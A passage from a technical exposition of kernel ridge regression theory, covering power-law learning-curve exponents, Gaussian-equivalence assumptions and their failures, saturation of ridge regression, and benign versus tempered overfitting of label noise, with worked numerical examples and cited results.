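For λ_i = i^(-2) without a ridge, the right side is 0.33, so every direction except the first gets worse before it gets better.

The training error obeys a simple relation as well: it is the test error E multiplied by (δ/(nν))². With n = 100 and δ = 0.01, training error is about 6% of test error. Replacing ν by 1/Tr G and solving for E gives

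E ≈ n · yᵀG²y/(Tr G)²,

an old formula called generalized cross-validation. It needs only the kernel matrix and the labels. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove that it tracks the true test error over a whole range of ridges, including zero, under the same conditions as their proof of the formulas above.

### From physics arguments to proofs

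Simon and colleagues trace the error formula to Sollich, who derived it in 2001 for Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel ridge regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan applied it to wide neural networks in 2020. They derived it in two ways. One was the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that averages over several copies of a system and then extrapolates the number of copies to zero. Neither the replica method nor the heuristic argument above is rigorous.

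Simon and colleagues tested the formula before anyone had a general proof. They compared its predictions with kernel regression and with trained networks that had four hidden layers, each 500 neurons wide, on synthetic inputs and on two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The predictions agreed well with the results in every case, and in one test this held for networks only 20 neurons wide.

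In *Dimension free ridge regression*, Cheng and Montanari (2022) proved the formulas in a form that does not depend on the number of features, which may be infinite. The predicted bias has a relative error of about n^(-1/2), and the predicted variance about 1/n, up to logarithms. The result requires quadratic expressions in the features, such as q_i above, to stay close to their averages. Features with independent components satisfy this, but most nonlinear kernels on a sphere do not. The target must also be very smooth, with Σ v_i²/λ_i² finite. For power laws this requires b > 1 + 2a, which excludes most targets of interest.

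Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed the second restriction and relaxed the first. Their proof covers any target with finite variance and splits the features at some rank m larger than n. Quadratic expressions in the features below m must concentrate, though more loosely than before, and the features above m must together act as an extra ridge, as they do in benign overfitting. In its simplest form, their error bound contains the sixth power of 1/(δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i), so it is informative only if the ridge or the tail sum does not vanish. It is therefore uninformative for a power law with a > 1 and no ridge, because the tail sum beyond rank n shrinks as n^(1−a).

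For inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, the theorem guarantees a relative error of at most about d^(-1/4), up to logarithms, which is 0.45 for d = 24 without the logarithms. Their simulations at d = 24, with 2 to 20,000 samples and no ridge, match the formula far more closely than this bound requires, through several peaks and drops. The formula also closely matched results on MNIST with three standard kernels, using eigenvalues and coefficients estimated from 25,000 images. Nobody has verified the proof's conditions for such data, so the theorems do not yet guarantee the agreement on MNIST.

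Until recently, researchers had checked the conditions for specific nonlinear kernels only with isotropic inputs. In 2026, Rizzi and colleagues extended the result to Gaussian inputs with a power-law covariance. Their theorem covers polynomial targets and kernels that are polynomials of fixed degree in x·x', and the relative error goes to zero as the sample grows. This setting is the closest to what natural images suggest, but the theorem does not cover non-polynomial kernels, such as the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of standard networks.

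### The Gaussian premise and where it fails

Most of the physics derivations replace the values φ_1(x), φ_2(x), … with independent Gaussian variables, which is a stronger assumption than the heuristic argument needs. The assumption is not literally true for any kernel on low-dimensional inputs. On a circle, for example, cos θ and cos 2θ are uncorrelated, but cos θ determines cos 2θ because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The formula still holds despite such dependence as long as many training points contribute to each average.

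A ridge helps to ensure that. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, compared general kernel features with independent ones for power-law spectra. They call a ridge strong if δ/n is at least of the order of λ_n, and they proved the same upper bounds on bias and variance for both kinds of features when the ridge is strong. In an experiment on the interval from 0 to 1, errors decayed at the same rates with sine-wave features as with independent Gaussian or ±1 features that had the same eigenvalues. The equivalence fails with a weak ridge. As n grew, the variance of a Laplace kernel stayed bounded, as it does for independent features, but the variance of the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer kept rising.

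*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) works out in full a case where the prediction fails. The kernel is the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the distance between two inputs. The inputs lie on a line, with a density proportional to |x|^χ near zero, and the target is the sign of x. A positive χ means that data are scarce near the boundary between the two classes, as they often seem to be in real classification problems.

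Without a ridge, the fitted function is nearly linear between neighbouring training points, and nearly all the error comes from the gap between the last negative point and the first positive one. That gap contains about 1/n of the probability for any χ, so the error falls as 1/n. For χ = 1, however, the formula predicts an error that falls as n^(-4/3), because the eigenvalues fall as i^(-2) and the squared target coefficients fall as i^(-7/3). Ignoring constants, this prediction is too low by a factor of about 20 at n = 10,000.

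The error in this example depends on the positions of two training points, so its relative fluctuations between samples do not shrink as n grows. The eigenfunctions also violate the Gaussian premise. Near zero, they all grow as |x|^(-χ/4), so they take large values at the same inputs, and each has a power-law tail instead of a Gaussian one.

In higher dimensions, more training points lie near the boundary, and the discrepancy fades. Tomasini and colleagues obtained the exponents there by scaling arguments, which they checked numerically in two dimensions. For χ = 1, their expressions give these values:

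| Input dimension | Actual exponent γ, no ridge | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

A two-class version of CIFAR-10 fits the same model with 35 effective dimensions and χ = 1.5. The two exponents then agree to three decimal places, which helps explain why the formula works so well on images. The failure still shows up in the disagreement between predictors trained without a ridge on different samples. Near the class boundary, this disagreement only halved while the sample size grew a hundredfold.

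A large enough ridge δ makes the formula hold in this example too, because it smooths the fit over a distance that contains many training points. In one dimension, δ must exceed roughly n^(-1/(1+χ)). For χ = 1, δ/n must therefore be above about n^(-3/2), while λ_n falls as n^(-2). A ridge can thus be strong by the definition of Cheng and colleagues and still be too weak for the formula to hold here.

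Label noise also affects which directions produce most of the error. Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024), in *Generalization Error of Spectral Algorithms*, compared the Gaussian-feature model with an exactly solvable one in which the inputs are n evenly spaced points on a circle and the features are waves. Two waves whose frequencies differ by n take identical values at every training point, so the learner cannot distinguish them. In the Gaussian model, an unresolved direction looks like random noise. With noisy labels and a well-chosen ridge, the two models have the same error to leading order, because the error comes from directions with eigenvalues well above λ_n, which both models resolve. Without noise, the error comes mostly from directions ranked around n unless the target is very smooth, and the two models disagree. Velikanov and colleagues conjecture that the agreement under noise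 holds for many other kinds of data, but they prove it only for these two models.

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are high-dimensional. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) reports non-universal behaviour for random features (the outputs of a layer with random, untrained weights) in the quadratic regime, where the sample size grows as the square of the input dimension.

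## The target function's place in the spectrum

Kernel regression accurately learns a target that lies along a leading eigenfunction and fails when the target lies along an eigenfunction whose rank is far above n, but most targets have components on many eigenfunctions. The target exponent b describes how fast those components shrink with rank, and it usually affects the learning curve more than the feature exponent a does.

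### The target exponent and the source condition

When the squared coefficients fall as v_i² ∝ i^(-b), the target's mean square Σ v_i² is finite only if b > 1, and the part beyond rank k has mean square

Σ_{i>k} v_i² ≈ k^(1−b)/(b−1).

For b = 1.1, 47% of the target lies beyond rank 1,000. For b = 2, only 0.06% does.

The coefficients of real targets vary irregularly from one rank to the next, so the decay exponent is more usefully defined by the tail sum than by individual terms. Li, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, put their condition on the tail sum, which allows individual coefficients to be zero. The exponent depends on both the target and the kernel, because another kernel on the same data has different eigenfunctions in a different order.

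Statisticians usually describe a whole class of problems instead of one target. Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, use two conditions. The capacity condition keeps the eigenvalues between two constant multiples of i^(-a), with a > 1. The source condition requires

Σ v_i²/λ_i^c ≤ R,

with c between 1 and 2. In terms of the source exponent r, c is 2r, so the boundary value of b is 1 + ac. At c = 1 the sum is the ridge penalty of the target itself. A target with b below 1 + a therefore has an infinite penalty, and no finite set of weights reproduces it exactly. Kernel regression can still approximate it.

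Anyone who turns to the original should know that Caponnetto and De Vito write b for the feature exponent.

### Learning without label noise

The learning-curve exponent follows from the bias formula. For a power law without a ridge, the factor 1/(1 − df2/n) is close to the constant a, so only the shrinkage error Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² affects the exponent. As before, J = ν^(-1/a) is the rank at which the eigenvalues fall to ν. Without a ridge, J is proportional to n.

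Beyond rank J the learner misses nearly everything, which costs about J^(1−b)/(b−1). Before rank J it misses a fraction of about ν/λ_i = (i/J)^a, which costs

J^(-2a) · Σ_{i≤J} i^(2a−b).

If b < 1 + 2a, this sum grows as J^(2a−b+1), and the cost is of order J^(1−b), the same as for the tail. If b > 1 + 2a, the sum converges. Nearly all of the error then comes from the first few directions, and it is of order J^(-2a). So

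excess risk ∝ n^(-γ), with γ = min(b−1, 2a).

The same exponent holds with a ridge as long as δ/n shrinks at least as fast as n^(-a). *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) derives it this way for Gaussian features. The derivation lets the number of features go to infinity before the number of samples, which the theorem it starts from does not cover, but the paper's simulations follow the predicted slopes closely.

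Long, Peng and Wu (2024), in *A Duality Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression in the Noiseless Regime*, proved the rate without the Gaussian assumption, up to logarithms. Their motivation was scientific computing, where labels come from simulations and have almost no noise. They also proved that no method can beat n^(1−b) on the whole class, because some nonzero combination of the first n + 1 eigenfunctions vanishes at all n training inputs. This function and its negative both give all-zero labels, so no method can distinguish them, and the source condition lets their mean square be as large as a constant multiple of λ_{n+1}^c, which scales as n^(-ac) = n^(1−b).

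The proof requires Σ λ_i^c to be finite, and therefore b > 2. The measured values of b for image-classification targets are all well below 2, so the exponent for these targets is based on the formula and experiments, not the proof.

### Learning with label noise

Label noise adds a variance of about s²·df2/n when df2 is well below n, and df2 is proportional to J. A ridge can hold J below n. Up to constants, the excess risk for b < 1 + 2a is then

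J^(1−b) + s²J/n.

A larger J captures more of the target and also more of the noise. The best choice is J ≈ (n/s²)^(1/b), which gives

excess risk ∝ (s²/n)^((b−1)/b).

With label noise and the best ridge, the excess risk falls as n^(-γ), where γ = (b−1)/b is always below 1. For b = 2, s² = 1 and 10,000 samples, the best ridge resolves about 100 directions and the excess risk is of order 0.01. With noiseless labels it would be of order 0.0001. The best ridge for noisy labels has δ/n ≈ n^(-a/b), so if the loss sums the squared errors, δ should grow with n when b > a and shrink when b < a.

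Caponnetto and De Vito proved that ridge regression attains this rate for every target in their class with c > 1, and that no method has a better worst-case rate. Their lower bound also uses a counting argument. To reach an error ε, a learner must estimate about ε^(-1/(b−1)) directions correctly, and there is a family of targets, exponentially large in that number, whose members all lie within a distance of order ε of one another. The n noisy labels carry at most about nε/s² units of information about which target produced them. They can identify the target only if nε/s² exceeds ε^(-1/(b−1)), and solving for ε gives the rate above.

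The hardest target in a worst-case bound may change with the sample size, whereas a real learner faces a single target as the data grow. To address this, Caponnetto and De Vito also proved that for any learning method and any exponent even slightly larger than (b−1)/b, the class contains a fixed problem on which the method does no better than that exponent at infinitely many sample sizes.

### The crossover from noiseless to noisy

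A sample of size n cannot resolve more than about n directions. The noise affects the best choice of J only once (n/s²)^(1/b) falls below n, which happens at

n ≈ (1/s²)^(1/(b−1)).

Below this sample size, the learning curve follows the noiseless exponent b−1, even though the labels are noisy. Above it, the exponent drops to (b−1)/b with the best ridge penalty, and without a ridge the curve levels off at a height proportional to s². Cui and colleagues, who worked out this crossover, explain that a fit to a small sample learns the strong directions well and absorbs the noise in many weak directions that contribute little to predictions.

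If the noise variance is 1% of the target's variance and we ignore constants, the crossover comes at 100 samples for b = 2, about 360,000 for b = 1.36 and 10^20 for b = 1.1. For a target with a heavy tail, the error from unresolved directions therefore hides modest noise at any realistic sample size.

Around 2020, two groups reported exponents well above the classical ones, and one of them attributed the gap to the difference between typical and worst-case targets. Cui and colleagues resolved the discrepancy by showing that the classical theory assumed noisy labels with a tuned ridge, while the newer work used noiseless labels. The two agree once the noise level and the ridge match.

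A fixed ridge adds another bend to the learning curve. *Supplementary material to Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Ridge Regression* gives an example with a = 2.5, b = 3.5 and δ = 0.0001. The excess risk first falls as n^(-2.5). At around 460 samples, δ/n overtakes the ridgeless level of ν, and the decay slows to n^(-1). With a noise standard deviation of 0.0003, it slows again, to n^(-0.6), at around 4,100 samples. So an exponent fitted over one or two decades of n may describe any of these stages, or a bend between them.

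### Saturation

Ridge regression cannot take full advantage of a target with b > 1 + 2a because it shrinks every direction, including the strongest. A direction whose eigenvalue is 100 times ν still loses 1% of its coefficient. When a target lies almost entirely on the first few eigenfunctions, this shrinkage is the main source of bias, and the bias falls only as ν². Reducing ν lowers the bias but lets in more noise. Balancing J^(-2a) against s²J/n gives γ = 2a/(2a+1), however large b is.

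Researchers had conjectured for decades that no choice of ridge could avoid this, and Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) proved it in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*. Their lower bound applies to every nonzero target that is smooth enough, not just the worst one, and to any ridge for which δ/n goes to zero. It requires noise at every input and a mild continuity condition on the kernel.

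Gradient descent and iterated ridge regression shrink coefficients in directions with large eigenvalues less than ridge regression does. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps, stopped at time t, leaves a fraction e^(-λ_i t) of coefficient i unlearned. With t = 1/ν, the direction that lost 1% under ridge regression loses only a fraction e^(-100). Iterated ridge regression repeatedly fits the residuals with the same ridge, leaving a fraction [ν/(λ_i + ν)]^p unlearned after p rounds.

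Li, Gan and colleagues derived the whole learning curve for such algorithms with noisy labels, including the constants. The excess risk is a bias plus a variance, as for ridge regression, with each algorithm's own shrinkage in place of L_i. In strong directions, the missing fraction falls as (ν/λ_i)^q, where q is called the algorithm's qualification. It is 1 for ridge regression, p for iterated ridge regression and infinite for gradient descent. Saturation sets in at b = 1 + 2aq, so gradient descent reaches the exponent (b−1)/b for every b if it stops at the right time, which grows as n^(a/b). The theorem assumes that the eigenfunctions are not too concentrated at particular inputs. Li, Gan and colleagues verify this for periodic kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs and for dot-product kernels on a sphere or a suitably weighted ball.

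*Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) compares gradient descent with ridge regression on the target √2·sin(3πx/2), the second eigenfunction of the kernel min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1. Measured by the largest error at any point, gradient descent did better and showed no saturation.

Velikanov and colleagues found that, without label noise and with inputs evenly spaced on a circle, the limit of 2a applies to every algorithm that works by rescaling the directions of the kernel matrix. Any such algorithm's prediction is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points. If the prediction contains a wave of frequency k, it must also contain the wave of frequency k + n, whose amplitude is λ_{k+n}/λ_k times as large. This ratio is of order n^(-a), so squaring the amplitude gives an error of order n^(-2a) that no rescaling can remove.

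Saturation requires at least b > 3, because a > 1. Its effect is also fairly mild when there is noise. For a = 1.5 and b = 10, γ is 0.75 for ridge regression and 0.9 for gradient descent. Ignoring constants, this makes the excess risk of ridge regression about 8 times larger at a million samples.

### Measurements on digits and photographs

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, were among the first to compare a measured learning curve with the target's coefficients. They assigned labels of ±1 to odd and even digits in MNIST, and to two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. They ran kernel regression without a ridge and support vector machine classification, each with a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel. They averaged each learning curve over 400 runs and fitted its exponent over the last tenfold range of n. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and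 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with both kernels, and nearly the same for regression and classification.

They then predicted these numbers without using the learning curves. They computed the kernel matrix of a large sample, found its eigenvectors (kernel principal component analysis), and projected the label vector on each eigenvector to estimate v_i². The tail sums of these estimates had exponents corresponding to b = 1.36 for MNIST and b = 1.07 for CIFAR-10, which give predicted γ values of 0.36 and 0.07.

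The agreement is good for MNIST. It is weaker than it looks for CIFAR-10, because when the exponent is small, a small error in it greatly changes the amount of data needed. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^10 times as much data if γ = 0.1 and about 10^14 times as much if γ = 0.07. With either exponent, more data alone will not much improve the performance of this kind of kernel on CIFAR-10.

Spigler and colleagues also asked why the exponents were not even smaller. On d-dimensional inputs, about f^d waves have frequency below f, so a target whose squared Fourier coefficients fall as f^(-τ) has b = τ/d. If the kernel's Fourier transform falls as f^(-κ), then a = κ/d. For training points on a regular lattice, they proved that γ = min(τ − d, 2κ)/d, which equals min(b − 1, 2a). In simulations with random points on a sphere, the exponents approached the same values.

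In high dimensions this makes learning very slow unless the target is extremely smooth. With d = 784 pixels, an exponent of 0.4 would require a target with about 157 derivatives, which is implausible. But as the sample grows, the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks in MNIST as it would for 15-dimensional data, and in CIFAR-10 as it would for 35-dimensional data. With d = 15, the MNIST target needs only about three derivatives.

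### Does a steeper spectrum make learning easier?

Fast eigenvalue decay leaves the data with few effective dimensions, but that is not enough to make a learning problem easy. For the same spectrum, with a = 1.5 and noiseless labels, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^10 times more data if the target has b = 1.1, and ten times more if it has b = 2.

If every kernel eigenvalue is squared while the target and the eigenfunctions stay the same, the feature exponent doubles, but each v_i keeps its value and its rank, so b does not change. The learner still resolves about n directions and misses the rest. The noiseless exponent remains b−1, and the exponent with noise and the best ridge remains (b−1)/b, unless the target was already saturated.

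The claim usually comes from holding the source exponent r fixed instead. Because b = 1 + 2ar, increasing a then increases b, and γ = 2ar rises in proportion to a. This is correct, but increasing a at fixed r also moves the target towards the leading eigenfunctions. Changing the kernel on a real dataset changes r too.

Cui and colleagues estimated a and r for three datasets by fitting tail sums computed over each whole dataset. They chose the range of ranks for the fit by eye, so the values are approximate. The last two columns follow from a and r.

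| Dataset and kernel | a | r | b | γ without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, polynomial | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), polynomial | 1.3 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.097 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Superconductivity, Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.046 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The dataset with the steepest spectrum has the slowest learning curve. Its target, the critical temperature of superconducting materials, differs from those of the other datasets, so the two MNIST rows are the fairer comparison. The labels are the same in both, and γ falls slightly when a rises from 1.2 to 1.65. The measured learning curves agreed well with the predictions, although with added noise and a tuned ridge, the noisy and noiseless slopes are often too close to tell apart (0.20 and 0.25 for the superconductors).

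The feature exponent does change other things. It sets the saturation point 1 + 2a and the best size of the ridge. It also changes the constant in front of the power law. For noiseless labels and no ridge, with b < 1 + 2a, integrating the bias formula gives

excess risk ≈ (C/n)^(b−1) · π(1−q)/sin(πq), with q = (b−1)/a and C = (π/a)/sin(π/a).

For b = 1.5 this is n^(-0.5) times 5.5 at a = 1.1, 3.8 at a = 1.5, 4.2 at a = 2 and 7.6 at a = 4. The best spectrum has a = b, and a steeper one is worse. In Bayesian terms, the eigenvalues are a guess at the relative sizes of the squared coefficients, and the guess is right when a = b.

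Velikanov and colleagues found the same dividing line when they looked for the best algorithm for noiseless labels. At a = b, the best algorithm fits the labels exactly. With a steeper spectrum it underfits, as a ridge does, and with a flatter one it overshoots the labels, which corresponds to a negative ridge. Short of saturation, these adjustments improve the constant but leave the exponent at b−1.

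Steep spectra and fast learning go together in one common case, when data with the same smoothness occupy fewer dimensions. Both κ/d and τ/d then rise, and a and b increase together. The faster learning comes from the increase in b.

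## What a power-law spectrum does to noise in the labels

Without a ridge, a kernel with infinitely many features reproduces every training label exactly, including the errors in the labels. With a power-law spectrum, the price of doing so has a simple formula. The variance is s²·df2/(n − df2), and without a ridge df1 equals n. Dividing top and bottom by n leaves only the ratio df2/df1, which tends to 1 − 1/a:

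variance → s² · (1 − 1/a)/(1/a) = s²(a − 1).

Label noise adds 0.25s² to the excess risk for a = 1.25, s² for a = 2 and 2s² for a = 3, and more data does not reduce it. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) derived this limit in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, using the Gaussian-feature formulas. Rizzi and colleagues studied polynomial kernels on strongly anisotropic Gaussian inputs, where the feature exponent equals the input exponent α up to logarithms. They also found a variance proportional to s²(α − 1) and independent of n.

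A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, so with plenty of data its prediction is the true value plus one label's error, and its excess risk is s². Noise adds the same amount to the excess risk of a ridgeless kernel with a = 2. With a = 1.25 it adds s²/4, the same as for a rule that averages the four nearest labels.

### Where the noise goes

The learned fractions L_i must sum to n, but the variance depends on the sum of their squares, df2. If 100 samples are fitted with 1,000 equal directions, each L_i is 0.1, so df2 is 10 and the variance is 0.11s². With 110 equal directions, as in the double descent example, the variance is 10s².

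Fitting label noise with many weak directions adds little test error because their contributions mostly cancel at new inputs. To reproduce an error ε in one label, the smallest-weight solution combines all N weak features, with signs that match their values at that training point, so their contributions add up to ε. At a new input the features take unrelated values, and the sum is only about ε/√N. Adding the squares over n labels with noise variance s² gives a test error of about s²n/N, which is 1% of s² when N = 100n. The fitted function has a narrow spike at each training point and is almost undisturbed elsewhere. The few strong directions cannot produce such spikes, and noise in each of them adds about s²/n to the test error.

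Bartlett and colleagues proved a version of this for unequal eigenvalues and features with independent components. Let k* be the first rank at which the tail's effective rank r_k reaches a certain constant multiple of n. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the variance is within constant factors of

s²(k*/n + n/R_k*),

where the first term comes from the strong directions and the second from the tail. Otherwise the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of s². For a power law, r_k ≈ k/(a − 1), so k* is proportional to (a − 1)n. The tail is flat enough to hide noise only beyond a rank that grows in step with the sample, and the variance therefore never vanishes.

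### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as n grows, when the labels are noisy. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the lowest possible value, which is s² in regression. It is tempered if the limit is finite but higher, and catastrophic if the error diverges. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the limit is no better than random guessing.

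Zhou and colleagues showed that, for a fixed spectrum, overfitting is benign if the limit of k/r_k is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. The table applies this to three spectra. Its last column follows from the variance formula for large n.

| Eigenvalues | k/r_k | Overfitting | Variance without a ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·log²(i+1)) | tends to 0 | benign | about s²/log n |
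| i^(-a), a > 1 | tends to a − 1 | tempered | s²(a − 1) |
| e^(-ci) | grows in proportion to k | catastrophic | about s²(cn − 1) |

With c = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, exponential decay multiplies the noise variance by 99. Mallinar and colleagues place the Gaussian kernel in the catastrophic class. The Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks are tempered, and their excess error falls as 1/d in the input dimension d. On a sphere in ten dimensions, the tangent kernel has a = 10/9, so the noise adds only 0.11s² to the error.

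Bartlett and colleagues considered eigenvalues i^(-a)·log^(-β)(i+1) and found that overfitting is benign only when a = 1 and β > 1, which is just fast enough for the sum of the eigenvalues to converge. Even then, the variance falls very slowly as the sample grows. For β = 2, solving the equations numerically gives about 0.18s² at 1,000 samples and 0.08s² at a million. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) likewise obtains only a logarithmic rate at this boundary. It also shows that the boundary depends on which norm the interpolating solution minimises. For ℓ_q norms with q between 1 and 2, the critical exponent is 2(q − 1)/q, or 2/3 for q = 1.5. Its conditions do not establish benign overfitting for faster decay.

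The restriction is much looser when the dimension can grow with the sample. Bartlett and colleagues added the same small variance to each of p directions of an exponentially decaying spectrum. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. With 1,000 samples, 100,000 directions and a total added variance of 1, every term in their error bound is at most 1%, ignoring constants. A little measurement noise in the inputs can therefore make catastrophic overfitting benign. When the dimension d grows with n, the variance also peaks where n is near d^m for a whole number m.

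Trained networks appear to overfit in a tempered way. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) with some labels randomly flipped, until it fit every label exactly. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and this increase persisted as the training set grew. On MNIST, a smaller network's overfitting was tempered when it was trained to an exact fit but benign after a single pass through the data.

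### What a fixed ridge buys and costs

A fixed ridge δ > 0 removes the noise floor. Once n is large, ν is close to δ/n, so df2 grows only as n^(1/a) and

variance ∝ s² · n^(1/a)/n = s² · n^(-1+1/a).

Barzilai and Shamir (2024) proved this rate as an upper bound in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, without assuming Gaussian features.

The ridge also cuts the number of resolved directions from about n to about n^(1/a). For targets with b below 1 + 2a, the bias then falls as n^(-(b−1)/a) instead of n^(-(b−1)). For smoother targets it falls as n^(-2) instead of n^(-2a).

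With 10,000 samples and a = b = 2, so that λ_i and v_i² both equal i^(-2), the bias without a ridge is 0.00025 and the variance is s². A ridge of δ = 1 raises the bias to 0.0079 and lowers the variance to 0.0079s². The ridge gives a smaller total error if s² exceeds about 0.0077, which is 0.5% of the target's variance. If the labels are cleaner than that, fitting them exactly gives a smaller error.

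### Interpolation when the input dimension is fixed

The limit s²(a − 1) rests on formulas that assume well-behaved features. Li, Zhang and Lin, who also proved the saturation result, established a lower bound without that assumption in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*. Their theorem has four premises:

- the eigenvalues lie between two constant multiples of i^(-a), with a > 1;
- Σ λ_i^t φ_i(x)² is bounded over all inputs x for every t > 1/a, which holds, for example, if the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded;
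- the kernel is Hölder continuous, a mild smoothness condition;
- the noise variance is at least s² at every input.

Then for any ε > 0, once n is large enough, the excess risk of the ridgeless fit is with high probability at least a constant times s²n^(-ε).

Reducing the ridge can only increase the variance, so the proof needs a lower bound on the variance only at a small positive ridge, where the sample covariance is still reliable. Li and colleagues showed that the idealised formula holds down to δ/n of about n^(-a+ε). At that ridge, nearly n directions are resolved, so the variance is already almost s².

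The theorem rules out any power-law learning curve for kernel interpolation, but as Li and colleagues point out, it does not rule out decay as slow as 1/log n. The common summary that "kernel interpolation is inconsistent", meaning that its excess risk never goes to zero, is therefore slightly too strong. Constant lower bounds exist for narrower cases, including the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions and Sobolev kernels with a between 1 and 1.5. The new theorem covers a much larger class, including the tangent kernel on a sphere, so its bound also applies to a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, trained on data from a sphere until it fits noisy labels.

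*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) removes the continuity condition and measures the error in stricter norms. If e_i is the error in the coefficient on eigenfunction i, the excess risk is Σ e_i². The stricter norms use Σ e_i²/λ_i^t, with t between 0 and 1, which gives more weight to weak directions. Under the same conditions on the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, this sum grows at least about as fast as n^(ta), however small t is. Noise in weak directions barely affects the average prediction error, but it makes the fitted function rougher as n grows.

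Interpolation can still be a reasonable choice when the labels are nearly clean. Barzilai and Shamir stress that the excess risk can be small, because the variance is proportional to s². For the polynomial kernel on MNIST, with a = 1.2 and b = 1.36, if noise made up 1% of the target's variance, fitting it exactly would add 0.2% of that variance to the error. Ignoring constants, the unlearned part of the target would still be 3.6% at 10,000 samples, and would fall to the 0.2% added by noise only at around 30 million.

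This calculation relies on the constant s²(a − 1), which is less firmly established than the lower bound. Without assuming Gaussian features, Barzilai and Shamir could prove only that the variance grows no faster than s²n^(2(a−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For the tangent kernel on a sphere in d dimensions, the factor n^(2/(d−1)) at a million samples is 1.3 when d = 101 and 16 when d = 11. In three dimensions the bound is useless. The variance may actually grow with n in low dimensions. When Barzilai and Shamir fitted pure noise on a flat disk with the NNGP kernel of a three-layer network, the median variance over 100 trials appeared to keep rising with n. The variance also failed to level off in a tangent-kernel experiment by Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues.

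### When zero ridge is the best choice

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when a ridge stops being useful for a power-law spectrum and target, in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. Let r = δ/(nν) be the share of the n units of learning that the ridge uses up, so that training error is r² times test error. Then df1 = (1 − r)n. For b < 1 + 2a, the shrinkage error M grows as (1 − r)^(-(b−1)), because fewer directions are resolved. The total test error E = (M + s²)/(1 − df2/n) becomes

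E = a · [M_0(1 − r)^(-(b−1)) + s²] / [1 + (a − 1)r],

where M_0 is the shrinkage error without a ridge. A small r raises the numerator by M_0(b − 1)r, and it raises the denominator by a fraction (a − 1)r. The ridge does not help if M_0(b − 1) ≥ (a − 1)(M_0 + s²). The noiseless, ridgeless test error is E_0 = aM_0, so the condition is

s²/E_0 ≤ (b − a)/(a(a − 1)).

Simon and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the best ratio of training to test error to tend to zero. It requires that b ≥ a, meaning the target's coefficients fall at least as fast as the eigenvalues, and that the noise is small compared with what the model has yet to learn.

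With the MNIST exponents above, the right side is 0.67, so zero ridge is best if the noise variance is below two-thirds of E_0. With clean labels, raising the ridge until training error is a quarter of test error increases test error by about 17%. The Gaussian kernel on the same labels has a = 1.65 and b = 1.32, which violates b ≥ a. Its best ridge leaves training error at about 15% of test error even without noise.

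The condition compares s² with E_0, an error that shrinks as data accumulate. At a fixed noise level, E_0 eventually falls too low, and some ridge helps. For the polynomial kernel with 1% noise, this happens at roughly 100,000 samples, ignoring constants. Simon and colleagues therefore let the noise shrink in proportion to E_0 in their theorem. Otherwise, with enough data, any problem would resemble fitting pure noise, where the best ridge is infinite.

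They then tested the prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using a convolutional tangent kernel and exponents estimated from the same data. On all three, test error was lowest with almost no ridge. When they added artificial label noise, the best ridge became positive, as predicted. The two exponents and the noise level were enough to predict how test error varied with the ridge, up to a constant. The original labels showed no sign of a noise floor, which helps explain why exact fitting works so well on these benchmarks. These results are weaker evidence that it would work on datasets with careless or ambiguous labels.

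## From the exponent of the inputs to the exponent of nonlinear features

So far we have assumed the feature exponent a or estimated it from a kernel matrix. For many kernels, we can instead derive it from the covariance of the inputs. If a kernel depends only on the inner product of two Gaussian inputs, each feature eigenvalue is approximately a product of input eigenvalues σ_j, times a coefficient that depends only on the number of factors. Counting these products shows when the features inherit the input exponent α and when they have no single exponent.

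### The product rule

Take the kernel

K(x, x') = h_0 + h_1(x·x') + h_2(x·x')² + …,

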